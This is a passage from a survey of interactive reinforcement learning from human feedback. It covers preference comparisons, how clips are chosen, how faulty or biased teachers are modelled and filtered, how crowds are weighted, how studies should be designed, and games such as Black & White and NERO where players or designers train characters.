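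In three simulated walking and running tasks, a scripted teacher gave PEBBLE 1,400, 700 or 400 comparisons. With 1,400, PEBBLE's agents matched agents that the same learning algorithm had trained on the true reward. A new implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, also given 1,400, did not match agents that its own learning algorithm had trained on the true reward. When people taught Hopper a backflip, PEBBLE needed 50 comparisons and Christiano and colleagues' method needed 900. These numbers are only a rough guide to the difference between the methods, because researchers acted as the teachers in both cases and no score measured whether the two backflips were equally good.

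In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone, because their own exploration never reached anything worth comparing. Starting with demonstrations fixed this in Montezuma's Revenge, and across the games it typically halved the human time needed for the same performance. The researchers also generated extra comparisons without more human labeling by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstrations as better. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore, including Private Eye, where comparisons had otherwise made the agent much worse, but it hurt in Breakout, where the human demonstrations were poor.

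### Which clips to show

Any method has to choose which pairs to show. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that N clips form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so labeling all of them is not feasible. For example, 200 clips form 19,900 pairs, which would take about 22 hours to label at four seconds per pair.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed the teacher the ones on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit over random choice in Atari and dropped the method because it slowed training. In PEBBLE's tests, however, choosing pairs whose predicted preference was uncertain did help. Designers should therefore consider random choice a serious alternative, especially since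 it requires no extra computation.

One explanation for the mixed results is that models can disagree about pairs that teach the agent little. To open a window, a robot arm must grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm reaching for the handle and the other shows it pulling, the teacher will probably prefer the pulling, but this doesn't show the agent how to reach or pull any better. In a small test, Luan, Mu and colleagues (*STAIR*, 2025) confirmed that people tend to prefer clips from later in the task. If a task has five equally long stages and the teacher always prefers the later stage, a pair can reveal which action is better within a stage only when both clips come from the same stage, which happens in about one random pair in five.

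STAIR, their method, finds pairs from the same stage without anyone having to define the stages. It learns a temporal distance between states, which is small if the current policy easily gets from one to the other. For two clips, it averages four such distances: between their first states, between their last states, and between the first state of each and the last state of the other. It then scores each pair by

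(2 − stage distance) × (0.1 + disagreement)

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 and disagreement is measured among several reward models. A pair from the same stage, with a distance of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.4, scores 0.95. A pair from different stages, with a distance of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.6, scores 0.77 and loses, although the models disagree about it more. The first factor can at most halve a pair's score, so STAIR still shows some pairs from different stages.

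The table gives the success rates of a simulated arm that had to open a door, averaged over five runs.

| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

Success rates varied widely between runs with 500 comparisons, but the advantage at 2,000 was large. STAIR also beat PEBBLE in walking and running tasks that have no obvious stages.

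A scripted teacher made all the comparisons in these tests by adding up the true rewards, so clips from different stages were not hard for it to compare. People might find such clips hard to compare, in which case STAIR could help them even more. The only human evidence is that Luan and colleagues, acting as labelers themselves, judged STAIR's pairs to be from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's.

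Choosing among existing clips can't help if none of them is informative. *UBP2* (2026) therefore aims to make the agent's exploration more informative, since the supply of comparisons is limited.

### Comparing whole groups

The teacher can also help choose the clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviors next to each other. The teacher selects two groups, watches their clips side by side, removes any that don't belong and picks the better group. Lines across the chart show which clips the teacher has already compared and which comparisons the program suggests.

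Choosing between a group of five clips and a group of eight gives the reward model eight preferences, enough to include every clip at least once. In the researchers' trials, using all 40 possible pairs often left agents stuck with mediocre behavior, even though it might seem more efficient.

The paper's main result is a 69% increase in final reward over ordinary comparisons, averaged over six simulated tasks. The teachers in these tests were scripted, and the one using the new interface picked its groups by their true average rewards, which no human teacher would know. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, the new interface's advantage over ordinary comparisons was no longer statistically significant.

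They also asked ten people with experience in reinforcement learning to teach Hopper to move forward, spending 21 minutes with each interface.

| Measure | Groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Average final reward | 1,043 | 648 |
| Sessions with the better agent | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On average, people gave 87% more preferences with the group interface than with pairs, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants found pairs easier to use, and even the one who trained the best agent, using groups, described working with groups as more mentally demanding. The group interface therefore suits trained teachers with a limited number of clips better than casual volunteers.

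### What the teacher gives up

With live feedback, a teacher can disapprove of a turn and see the agent try something else a moment later. When a teacher compares clips, the behavior has already happened, possibly under an older policy. The teacher's choice has to update the reward model, and the agent has to train on that model, before the teacher sees any change. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, people gave preferences for three minutes and then waited about two minutes for retraining and new clips. With live feedback through COACH, a robot learned an entire behavior in less than two minutes.

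The teacher also can't steer the agent at the moment of a mistake. If a clip shows a car drifting towards a wall, the teacher can't take the wheel, as in HG-DAgger, or tell the car to turn right. They can only prefer another clip, and may not see the same mistake again for some time, because a program usually chooses the clips. Of the ten participants, seven disliked this lack of control over the pairs, and nine felt more in control with the groups. The group interface still only lets them choose which recordings to judge.

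The delay makes it harder for teachers to learn what their answers do. Sophie's players stopped using signals that had no visible effect, and a person comparing clips cannot immediately see whether an answer had any effect. But accepting the delay lets the game run far faster than anyone could watch. That speed is worth the delay for an Atari agent that needs 900 hours of play, but not for a small task that a teacher could finish live in a few minutes.

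## Detecting bad teaching, repairing it and testing whether teaching helped

Every method so far has to cope with teachers who are sometimes wrong, and an error rate alone doesn't show how much harm their mistakes do. Suppose two teachers are each wrong 20% of the time, one because they press the wrong key at random and the other because they always prefer the faster-moving clip. Collecting more answers will average out the first teacher's errors, but the second teacher's answers will keep training the agent to favor speed.

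### Six faults and how they show

| Fault | How it shows in the data | Does more of the same feedback help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The same question gets different answers | Yes |
| Drifting standards | Similar behavior gets different scores early and late in training | No, if the agent pools old and new scores |
| Short-sighted judgement | Answers depend mostly on how a clip ends | No |
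| Bias towards a feature | The same wrong answer recurs wherever the feature appears | No |
| Disagreement between teachers | Each teacher is consistent, but they contradict each other | It shows what most teachers want, not who is right |
| Inattention | Answers stop, or stay the same whatever the agent does | Only if the teacher guesses at random |

If a teacher who is right 80% of the time answers a question five times and errs at random, the majority answer is right 94% of the time. If a bias lowers the teacher's accuracy on a question to 40%, the majority answer is right only 32% of the time.

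Even random errors take a lot of feedback to average out. By the policy-shaping formula, an agent can be more than 95% sure of an action after two net approvals from a teacher who is right 90% of the time, which takes two or three labels on average. With a teacher who is right 60% of the time, it needs eight net approvals, which takes nearly 40 labels on average. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested the effect of such errors on Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. When a scripted teacher gave unlimited feedback with 40% of it reversed, the agent still learned, though slowly. With limited feedback, it did much worse and eventually lost what it had learned.

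A designer can measure how often a teacher makes random mistakes by asking some questions twice. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% when ε is 10%. Yu, Aronson and colleagues found in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* that crowdworkers labeled the same data less consistently on a scale than with a yes or no. This is partly because a scale offers more ways to differ, including small changes such as rating a clip 7 and later 8.

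Asking a teacher the same question twice doesn't reveal a bias, because a biased teacher gives the same wrong answer both times. The designer needs an independent standard, such as the game's score. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two datasets of a simulated hand handling a pen. Random answers would contradict it about 50% of the time, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the 60%. Treating the labelers' answers as noise assumes that the reward is right, but they may have cared about something it doesn't measure.

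Drifting standards are a problem only if the algorithm depends on the same behavior getting the same score throughout. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows the teacher four earlier clips with their scores. Two have predicted rewards similar to the new clip's, and two show similar movement. The teacher can revise the old scores. With about 300 human scores, a simulated robot arm learned to press a button. Only a few people tried the interface, and the researchers compared them with a scripted teacher and the true reward, so the results don't isolate the benefit of showing old clips.

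A person's takeovers also vary in timing across similar situations. *GAINS* (2026) attributes this to reaction delay, fatigue and subjective judgement. To reduce the damage from inconsistent interventions, its method learns the whole distribution of returns that can follow an action, rather than trying to estimate the delay.

### B-Pref's scripted teachers

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so most tests of preference learning use a scripted teacher that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made the scripted teachers less perfect. They added two settings, β and γ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

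P(A) = exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ(A)) / [exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ(A)) + exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ(B))]

where H is the number of steps in a clip and rₜ is the true reward at step t. A large β makes the teacher reliable, and β = 0 makes every answer a coin flip. If γ is below 1, the end of the clip counts more than the beginning.

| Teacher | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more true reward |
| Stoc | Follows the formula with β = 1 and γ = 1 |
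| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so a step ten before the end counts 35% as much as the last |

Stoc errs more often when two clips earn similar points. If they earn 10 and 9, it picks the worse one 27% of the time, but if they earn 10 and 5, it does so less than 1% of the time. Mistake picks the worse clip 10% of the time in both cases, so it models accidentally pressing the wrong button better than it models difficulty choosing between similar clips.

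Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with PEBBLE and with a newer implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method. They scored the walking agents by dividing their return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the robot-arm agents by success rate. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced better agents than Oracle, so a teacher who may answer "neither" (Skip) or "about the same" (Equal) can be more useful than one who must always choose.

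Each of these teachers has a single fault that never changes. None gets tired, raises its standards or disagrees with another teacher, and apart from Myopic, none favors an irrelevant feature of the clip. Lee and colleagues point out that combining several faults would be straightforward. Real teachers may also err more often than Mistake does. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%.

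Results with scripted teachers can predict results with human teachers fairly well. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 78.6 with scripted preferences and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets of recorded behavior. But the difference varied. Switching from scripted to human preferences lowered the score for one two-legged walker from 108.1 to 90.8 and slightly raised the score for a one-legged hopper.

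### Errors that follow the behavior

People are more likely to misjudge some clips than others. They may confuse two similar clips or miss a partly hidden ball. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) built scripted teachers whose errors depend on such features and used them to test *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences.

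RIME accepts labels that are close to the reward model's predictions and reverses labels that strongly contradict them. This works for random errors because a model trained on mostly correct labels will predict the right answer. But if a teacher keeps making the same mistake, the model can learn it, and the wrong labels will then match its predictions. RIME also has little basis for judging a label when the model has no firm prediction.

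The table gives the final returns, averaged over five runs, of agents trained with RIME when 30% of the labels were wrong. A lower return means the errors did more damage.

| Where the teacher errs | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips with similar states and actions | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that a neural network encodes similarly | 663 | 369 | 230 |
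| Clips with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Unsure pairs, especially with similar states and actions | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Unsure pairs, especially with different joint forces | 338 | 403 | 130 |

For HalfCheetah and Quadruped, every pattern of errors did more damage than random errors, but for Walker most did less. The standard deviations often exceed 100, so individual scores mean little. Better evidence comes from the tests with only 10% of the labels wrong, where patterned errors did more damage in 20 of 24 comparisons. In the worst case, with 40% wrong, HalfCheetah scored 309 with random errors and almost nothing when the errors fell on similar clips for which the model's predictions were uncertain.

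The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter errors, including PEBBLE. RIME came first in 6% of the tests on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. RIME was clearly a poor choice for HalfCheetah, but it won more than an equal share of the tests on the other two robots.

Patterned errors can also be nearly harmless. A small vision-language model, which judges images from written instructions, was wrong 46% of the time when it compared pictures of the pole on its cart. The agent trained on its answers still learned to balance the pole reasonably well, while random errors at the same rate made the agent fail completely. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical pictures, where the choice hardly mattered. In a robot soccer task, the model was wrong about as often, and the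 agent did not learn to score. Li and colleagues did not test human teachers, so it is unclear which of these error patterns people produce.

### Filtering suspect feedback

CANDERE-COACH applies a similar filter to live approval and disapproval. Before training, a classifier learns from a small set of reliable labels, typically 25 to 40, to predict whether the teacher would approve of an action. During training, it handles each batch of labels as follows:

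1. It gives every label a loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that label. If it thinks "good" has a probability of 0.9, a "good" gets a loss of 0.11 and a "bad" gets 2.3.
2. It keeps the labels with the smallest losses. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time, it keeps 70 out of 100.
3. It reverses a set number of the labels with the largest losses.
4. The agent and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed labels.

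With 30% of the labels wrong, CANDERE-COACH outperformed Deep COACH in all three test tasks: balancing the pole, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to unlock a door. It even beat a version of Deep COACH that received the same reliable labels at the start, so those labels don't fully explain its advantage. In the pole task, filtering raised the share of correct labels to about 95%, provided the classifier kept learning as the agent reached new states. With 40% wrong, CANDERE-COACH still did best, but its spacecraft no longer landed well enough to count as a success. With 20% wrong, Deep COACH did nearly as well on the two easier tasks if it had the reliable labels.

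The method assumes that the designer knows the error rate, that "good" and "bad" are equally likely to be wrong, and that each action has one correct label in each state. The designer can roughly estimate the error rate by asking the teacher some questions twice. The assumption of one correct label is harder to defend, because it conflicts with the idea behind COACH that teachers praise an action less once it is normal. A teacher who starts to disapprove of a mediocre route contradicts their own earlier labels, so the filter may turn the new "bad" back into "good". This could not happen in Li, Das and Taylor's work, because they used a scripted teacher with fixed standards. The filter is safer for tasks where the correct label doesn't depend on the agent's skill.

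### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores within five seconds

*Pref-GUIDE* addresses changes in teachers' standards. It reuses the scores that GUIDE's fifty teachers gave during five minutes of Bowling and ten minutes of each of the two maze games. Each score applies to a clip of three images and the agent's actions.

To check whether the teachers were consistent, the researchers arranged each person's clips on a map that placed similar ones close together. Neighboring clips often had very different scores, although this was less obvious in Bowling. The researchers also picked eight clips per game from one teacher and paired each with a closely matching clip from a different time. Some pairs looked almost identical but had very different scores.

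The researchers conclude that people first reward exploration and later expect results. The map shows that similar images received different scores, but it doesn't show why. Random slips, reaction delay or a teacher's memory of events before the clip could also explain the difference.

Pref-GUIDE's solution works whether or not changing standards cause the problem, as long as scores are consistent over short periods. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares all 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score counts as preferred, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the pair counts as a tie.

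For example, a teacher scores three clips 0.30, 0.36 and 0.60. The first two count as a tie, and the third beats both. If the teacher later becomes stricter and scores similar clips 0.5 lower, at −0.20, −0.14 and 0.10, the comparisons stay the same, but a model that predicted the scores themselves would have to fit contradictory numbers. The 45 pairs all come from ten scores, so they aren't 45 separate judgements. Comparing only nearby moments also discards information about whether one episode went better than another.

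Each teacher has a separate reward model, trained on the pairs of clips with the Bradley-Terry formula. In a second version, all fifty models compare the clips in each pair. If 35 of them rate clip A higher, its label is about 0.7 instead of a plain "preferred". A new reward model learns from these labels. After the teacher leaves, this model guides the agent for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games.

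| Game | One teacher's comparisons | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better than GUIDE with the top 15 teachers | Better than GUIDE |
| Find Treasure | Better than GUIDE with the top 15 teachers, slightly worse with all 50 | Better than GUIDE and the hand-coded reward |
| Hide-and-seek | Better than GUIDE with the top 15 teachers | Better than GUIDE and the hand-coded reward |

The top 15 are the teachers who did best on GUIDE's cognitive tests. Performance dropped when the researchers removed either the five-second window or the tie margin. In Bowling, but not in the maze games, training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting. Recording only the majority's choice in each vote worked less well than keeping the proportions.

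The hand-coded reward had been the upper bound in the original GUIDE experiment, so it is impressive that voting beat it. But voting uses feedback from fifty people, or 500 minutes of teaching for each maze game, whereas an agent trained with GUIDE uses ten minutes. The experiment shows that a reward model from a crowd can be better than one from an individual, but not that voting makes better use of a teacher's time.

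### When the minority is right

Voting removes individual quirks, but it also lets a majority override teachers who know better. Suppose 15 of 50 teachers notice that a seeker should block the exit, while the other 35 prefer to see it chase the hider. The label for blocking is 0.3, and the reward model learns to score it 0.85 points below chasing, since ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. Using the proportion of votes as the label makes the error smaller than a simple majority vote would, but the agent still learns to chase.

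In Pref-GUIDE, the 15 teachers with the best test results made up 30% of the group and cast 30% to 31% of the winning votes. The 15 with the worst results cast 29% to 30%. The researchers take this as a sign of balance, but it also means the vote gave the better teachers no extra influence.

Crowd-PrefRL estimates each teacher's reliability from how often the teachers agree with one another, so it can give more weight to reliable teachers without knowing the right answers. Suppose one teacher is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, less often than the best teacher alone. The best teacher agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, but those two agree with each other only 52% of the time. Based on these agreement rates, the weights would be 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the best teacher's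 answer always decides the vote.

In most of Chhan and colleagues' tests with simulated crowds, agents trained this way outperformed those trained on majority votes or on the best individual's answers. The method helped most when the teachers varied widely in reliability. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to policy shaping. Its algorithm estimates each teacher's accuracy during training and selects the queries expected to be most informative.

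Weighting lets a knowledgeable minority outweigh the majority only if the majority's errors are unrelated to each other. In the hide-and-seek example, the 35 teachers make the same mistake, so they agree and get high weights. Chhan and colleagues assume that most of the crowd judges by the right standard. Their method can still identify a group that consistently disagrees, and the designer can then ask those teachers for their reasons or train a separate agent for them.

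### Agents that choose their teacher

An agent with several teachers can also pick one to follow. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) studied this in a simulated 10-by-10 grid world with five teachers, all programs that had learned to reach the same goal but with different rewards. About 93% of the time, agents chose the teacher with the lowest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz suggest that agents prefer cautious, consistent teachers, and that this might make robots safer.

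The agent chose the teacher with the highest total reward so far. The table shows how much one episode would add to each teacher's total, excluding any extra penalty for running out of time.

| Teacher | Goal reward | Reward per step | 100 steps, no goal | Goal after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 | −10 | 98 |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 | −1 | 9.8 |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | 8 |
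| High penalty | 10 | −1 | −100 | −10 |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | −5 | 4 |

Mesto and Cruz explain that small step penalties keep a teacher's total high during the early failures, and that a teacher that gets ahead is chosen more often. This explanation is incomplete, because the low-penalty teacher has an even smaller penalty and a larger goal reward, so it should beat the conservative teacher in both columns. The teachers also trained with different starting positions and exploration rates, either of which could have affected the outcome.

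The conservative teacher isn't really more cautious than the balanced teacher, either, because its two rewards are exactly half as large, and halving every reward doesn't change which route is best. The result shows that adding up rewards measured on different scales is a poor way to choose a teacher. It provides little evidence about agents with other selection rules and none about human teachers, whom the experiment didn't include.

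A second experiment is more useful for deciding whether to rely on teachers at all. The goal moved every ten episodes, and the agent followed any advice it received. Wrong advice was always the worst possible move. Agents averaged 9.23 points when the teacher was always available and always right, 0.45 when availability and accuracy were both 60%, and −14.85 when both were 20%. Agents learning alone averaged −15.83. An agent that could learn to ignore bad advice would probably tolerate less accurate teachers.

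### A fair test of teaching

In *Encoding Intelligent Agents for Uncertain, Unknown, and Dynamic Tasks* (2009), Crandall, Goodrich and Lin proposed judging interactive learning by its return on human investment, meaning the agent's capabilities divided by the human effort spent on them. They also suggested measuring what the agent can eventually do (competence), how long it takes to become useful (time to competence), how much each interaction adds (leverage), and whether learning holds up when conditions change (robustness).

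The benefit of teaching is better measured as the improvement over an automatic learner per minute of human time than as return on human investment. Taken literally, the latter favors an agent that nobody taught, because its human effort is close to zero. If an automatic agent succeeds in 60% of episodes and ten minutes of teaching raise this to 75%, the teacher adds 1.5 percentage points per minute. If fifty teachers spend a total of 500 minutes to reach 85%, they add 0.05 points per minute. Human time should include instructions, practice, waiting and failed sessions, as well as the designer's time, which Crandall and colleagues do not separate from the user's.

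The first comparison should give the taught agent and an agent trained without a teacher the same number of environment steps. This shows whether teaching makes better use of experience, but it doesn't account for how much faster a simulator can run without a teacher. A second comparison should therefore let the untaught agent train at full speed for as long as the whole teaching session took.

The automatic agent also needs as much tuning as the taught one. In TAMER's Mountain Car experiment, whether the automatic agent caught up depended on how Knox and Stone had tuned it. It helps to include another agent that receives the same amount of feedback in shuffled order. If that agent does as well as the taught one, the content of the teaching made no difference.

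Both agents should then play levels that the teacher never saw, because the teacher may have fixed only the problems they noticed in the levels they watched. The designer should score the agents with a measure chosen in advance, not with the reward model, whose errors an agent can exploit.

Finally, a study needs enough teachers, and the researchers shouldn't be among them because they know what kind of feedback the algorithm is designed for, as in the comparison of COACH with TAMER. Running one person's feedback through the algorithm ten times still tests only one teacher. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, seven of ten people trained a better agent with the group interface. If the two interfaces were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. With ten people, at least nine would have to do better with the same method for the result to be significant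 at the usual 5% level.

Studies should report the results for every teacher's agent. Chhan and colleagues left out the two best and two worst of ten runs to limit the effect of outliers. That makes the average steadier, but someone planning to use the method needs to know how often it fails.

### Can teachers tell whether an update helped?

During training, a teacher has to decide from a few examples whether the agent is improving. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people do this. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect colored balls on a grid with lava, then corrected its moves. The system switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. This happened five times, and the researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

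One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

In the group that saw only the notice, the new policy did better on the corrected board in 74% of cases, but did better on average across 18 boards in only 65%. Some updates that looked like improvements were therefore harmful overall.

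When an update made the agent worse overall, people who watched the corrected board chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. They also ended up with better agents than people who saw a random board or only a notice.

Participants did not notice that the corrected board was less informative. All three groups rated the explanations about equally, and those who saw the corrected board felt most strongly that they could see the effect of their feedback. A designer therefore shouldn't choose a display by asking teachers which one they find helpful.

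The most effective display shows the board where the two policies' scores differ most. To find that board, the system must already be able to score both policies, so it could simply calculate which is better. Without a score, a designer could pick boards on which the policies behave most differently, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this. Their updates also came from a fixed set of trained policies, so the changes may have been easier to see than the small ones a learning agent makes.

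## Training characters and testers for commercial games

Interactive teaching can serve three purposes in commercial games, each with its own measure of success. Players can train characters as part of the game, and they have to enjoy the training. Developers can train characters before release, and they want a character with the right style. Level designers can train agents to test a level that is still under construction, and they want to know within minutes whether the level works.

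### The creature in Black & White

In Lionhead Studios' *Black & White* (2001), the player is a god who competes for villagers' worship and raises a creature to help. *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002) explains how the creature learns, drawing on an account by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer.

After the creature acts, the player can stroke it with the mouse to approve or slap it to disapprove. The creature also learns from orders, because it infers that the task it was given is worth doing. It imitates the player, the villagers and other creatures, and it learns from the results of its own actions. For example, a hungry creature may bite a fence, find that this doesn't satisfy its hunger, and leave fences alone in future.

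The creature forms opinions about classes of objects by building a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a judgment. Wexler reproduces an example in which a creature has attacked nine towns, with a table that arranges the player's feedback by each town's allegiance and defenses.

| Defense | Friendly towns | Enemy towns |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Celtic −1.0, Aztec −1.0 | Celtic 0.4 |
| Medium | Greek −1.0 | Greek 0.2, Aztec 0.0 |
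| Strong | Norse −1.0 | Norse −0.2, Greek −0.4 |

The algorithm splits the attacks by the attribute that best groups similar feedback values together. Splitting by allegiance puts all four scores of −1.0 in one group, while splitting by tribe or defenses would spread them across several. The tree therefore splits by allegiance first and rules out attacking friendly towns. It then splits enemy towns by defenses, since the average feedback is 0.4 for weak ones, 0.1 for medium ones and −0.3 for strong ones. A creature with this tree would attack a weakly defended Aztec enemy town, although it has never attacked one before.

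Nine responses are enough because the tree has only three attributes and each response concerns one completed action. Using orders as lessons is riskier, because a player who repeatedly orders attacks out of necessity also teaches the creature to attack on its own. Wexler considers the creature's inability to plan a drastic omission. The creature uses a fixed table to look up what to do about a desire such as hunger, so feedback can teach it what to eat but not a sequence of steps for getting food.

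The developers recall in Game Developer's *Postmortem* that the creature was "more of a gamble than he now seems". MCV's *Playing God is fun, but reigning in ambition is the real divine* estimates that the series sold 2.5 to 3 million copies. Sales figures don't measure how well the creatures learned. Wexler's paper, written for a university course, describes the design but doesn't test it.

### NERO: training as the whole game

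In *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*, Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005) presented a game that depends on learning. The player trains simulated robot soldiers that start with no skills, then sends 20 of them into battle against another player's team.

The player places enemies, gun turrets, flags and walls on a training field and sets sliders for how strongly to reward or punish behavior such as approaching an enemy or getting hit. Fifty robots then practice at once, and the player changes the field or the sliders after seeing what goes wrong, rather than judging individual actions. The player is in effect designing a reward function, but sees the results in minutes instead of the next morning.

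The game scores each robot on each behavior by how many standard deviations it is above or below the team's average, multiplies each score by the value of that behavior's slider, and adds up the results. Suppose the slider for approaching enemies is at 1 and the one for getting hit is at −0.5. A robot that is 1.2 standard deviations above average in approaching enemies and 0.8 above in getting hit has a fitness of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the rest of the team improves and this robot doesn't, its fitness falls, much as people praise an action less once it has become normal.

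Stanley and colleagues considered ordinary reinforcement learning unsuitable for this game. It would have to estimate the value of every possible action for every robot many times per second, its random exploratory moves would look odd, and it might make all the robots behave alike. They instead used neuroevolution, which improves a population of neural networks by selection. Each robot has its own network, which doesn't change during the robot's lifetime, and the game keeps replacing bad networks with the offspring of better ones.

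The first networks connect the robot's sensors directly to its controls for turning, moving and firing. Mutations change the strength of connections and occasionally add a connection or a node. An added node usually makes a network worse at first, so the algorithm, rtNEAT, protects new designs by grouping similar networks into species. In NERO, it repeats the following steps every 20 ticks of the game clock:

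1. Divide each robot's fitness by the number of robots in its species.
2. Among the robots whose networks have been active for at least 500 ticks, remove the network with the lowest result.
3. Recalculate the average fitness of each species.
4. Choose a species with a probability proportional to its average fitness, combine two of its networks and mutate the result.
5. After every fifth replacement, adjust how similar networks must be to share a species, aiming for four species, and regroup them all.
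6. Put the new network into the robot that lost its old one.

A robot with a fitness of 10 in a species of 20 scores 0.5 in the first step, while one with a fitness of 4 in a species of 2 scores 2. The weaker robot survives because its design is rare and may still improve.

The two time settings have to fit together. In 500 ticks the game makes 25 replacements, so at any moment 25 of the 50 robots are too new to remove. In general, the protected share of the population is

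I = m / (Pn)

where m is the minimum age in ticks, P is the number of robots and n is the number of ticks between replacements. With a replacement every 10 ticks instead of every 20, the share would be 500 / (50 × 10) = 1, and the algorithm would have no robot old enough to remove. The game also swaps a network only after its robot has returned to the starting area, so a new network can't benefit from a lucky position.

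In ten runs, 90% of the robots learned to approach a stationary enemy in an average of 100 seconds, as judged partly by eye. Aiming took much longer to learn, and the robots looked bad firing in all directions, so the programmers scripted the aiming. Other behavior surprised the programmers. When a player chased the robots with a joystick-controlled enemy, the robots learned to flee backwards so that they could keep shooting. When a player attacked a hallway that the robots were using, the robots switched to another one within two minutes.

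The training also made a difference in battle. A team trained to seek enemies won six of ten battles against a team trained to avoid them, lost three and tied one. The trainer of another team had noticed that chases often ended at the wall around the battlefield, so this team practised against a turret with its back to a wall. It won all ten battles against the seekers. This is a good example of a teacher adapting lessons to what the learners will face, but it is only one team, and the competitors in this first tournament were NERO's own programmers. Ordinary players also tried the game, which had been downloaded more than 50,000 times by 2006, but the tournament doesn't show how well they could train a team.

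### Making characters by taking over the controls

Developers usually script non-player characters by hand, which takes a lot of labor and gives designers little control. Borovikov, Harder and colleagues at Electronic Arts (2019) proposed in *Towards Interactive Training of Non-Player Characters in Video Games* that a designer play as the character, then watch it play alone and take over whenever it needs another demonstration. They wanted the character to play in the designer's style, so the demonstrations didn't have to be optimal.

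The model is a collection of lookup tables that record what the designer did in each situation. Some tables also include the last few actions, because habits show in sequences of moves. The tables differ in how coarsely they round numbers. If a table rounds distances down to the nearest 5 meters, enemies at 23 and 27 meters count as different situations. If it rounds down to the nearest 10, both count as 20 meters, and a lesson about one also applies to the other.

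The character first searches the most detailed tables, starting with the longest history of actions. If it finds no match, it tries shorter histories and then coarser tables. When it finds a match, it repeats one of the actions the designer took in that situation. If nothing matches, it takes a default action, such as standing still.

Each new demonstration gets its own set of tables, and the character checks the newest set first. Suppose the designer has rushed at a distant enemy nine times and now takes cover in the same situation. A model trained on all ten examples equally, as in DAgger, would still mostly rush, but this character takes cover immediately. But a careless correction also overrides all earlier demonstrations, and searching the tables takes longer as demonstrations accumulate.

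The researchers tried the method in an open-world shooter that was still in development. The character learned to approach and attack an enemy after about 40 seconds of human play, and then rarely needed the default. However, they measured how often the character found a matching situation in its table, not how well it fought. A table coarse enough to match every situation would score 100% even if its actions were useless.

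They also taught agents in two standard test tasks. In Mountain Car, the agent often succeeded after a few episodes with demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, the human player was less skilled. The agent did much better than random play but solved few episodes.

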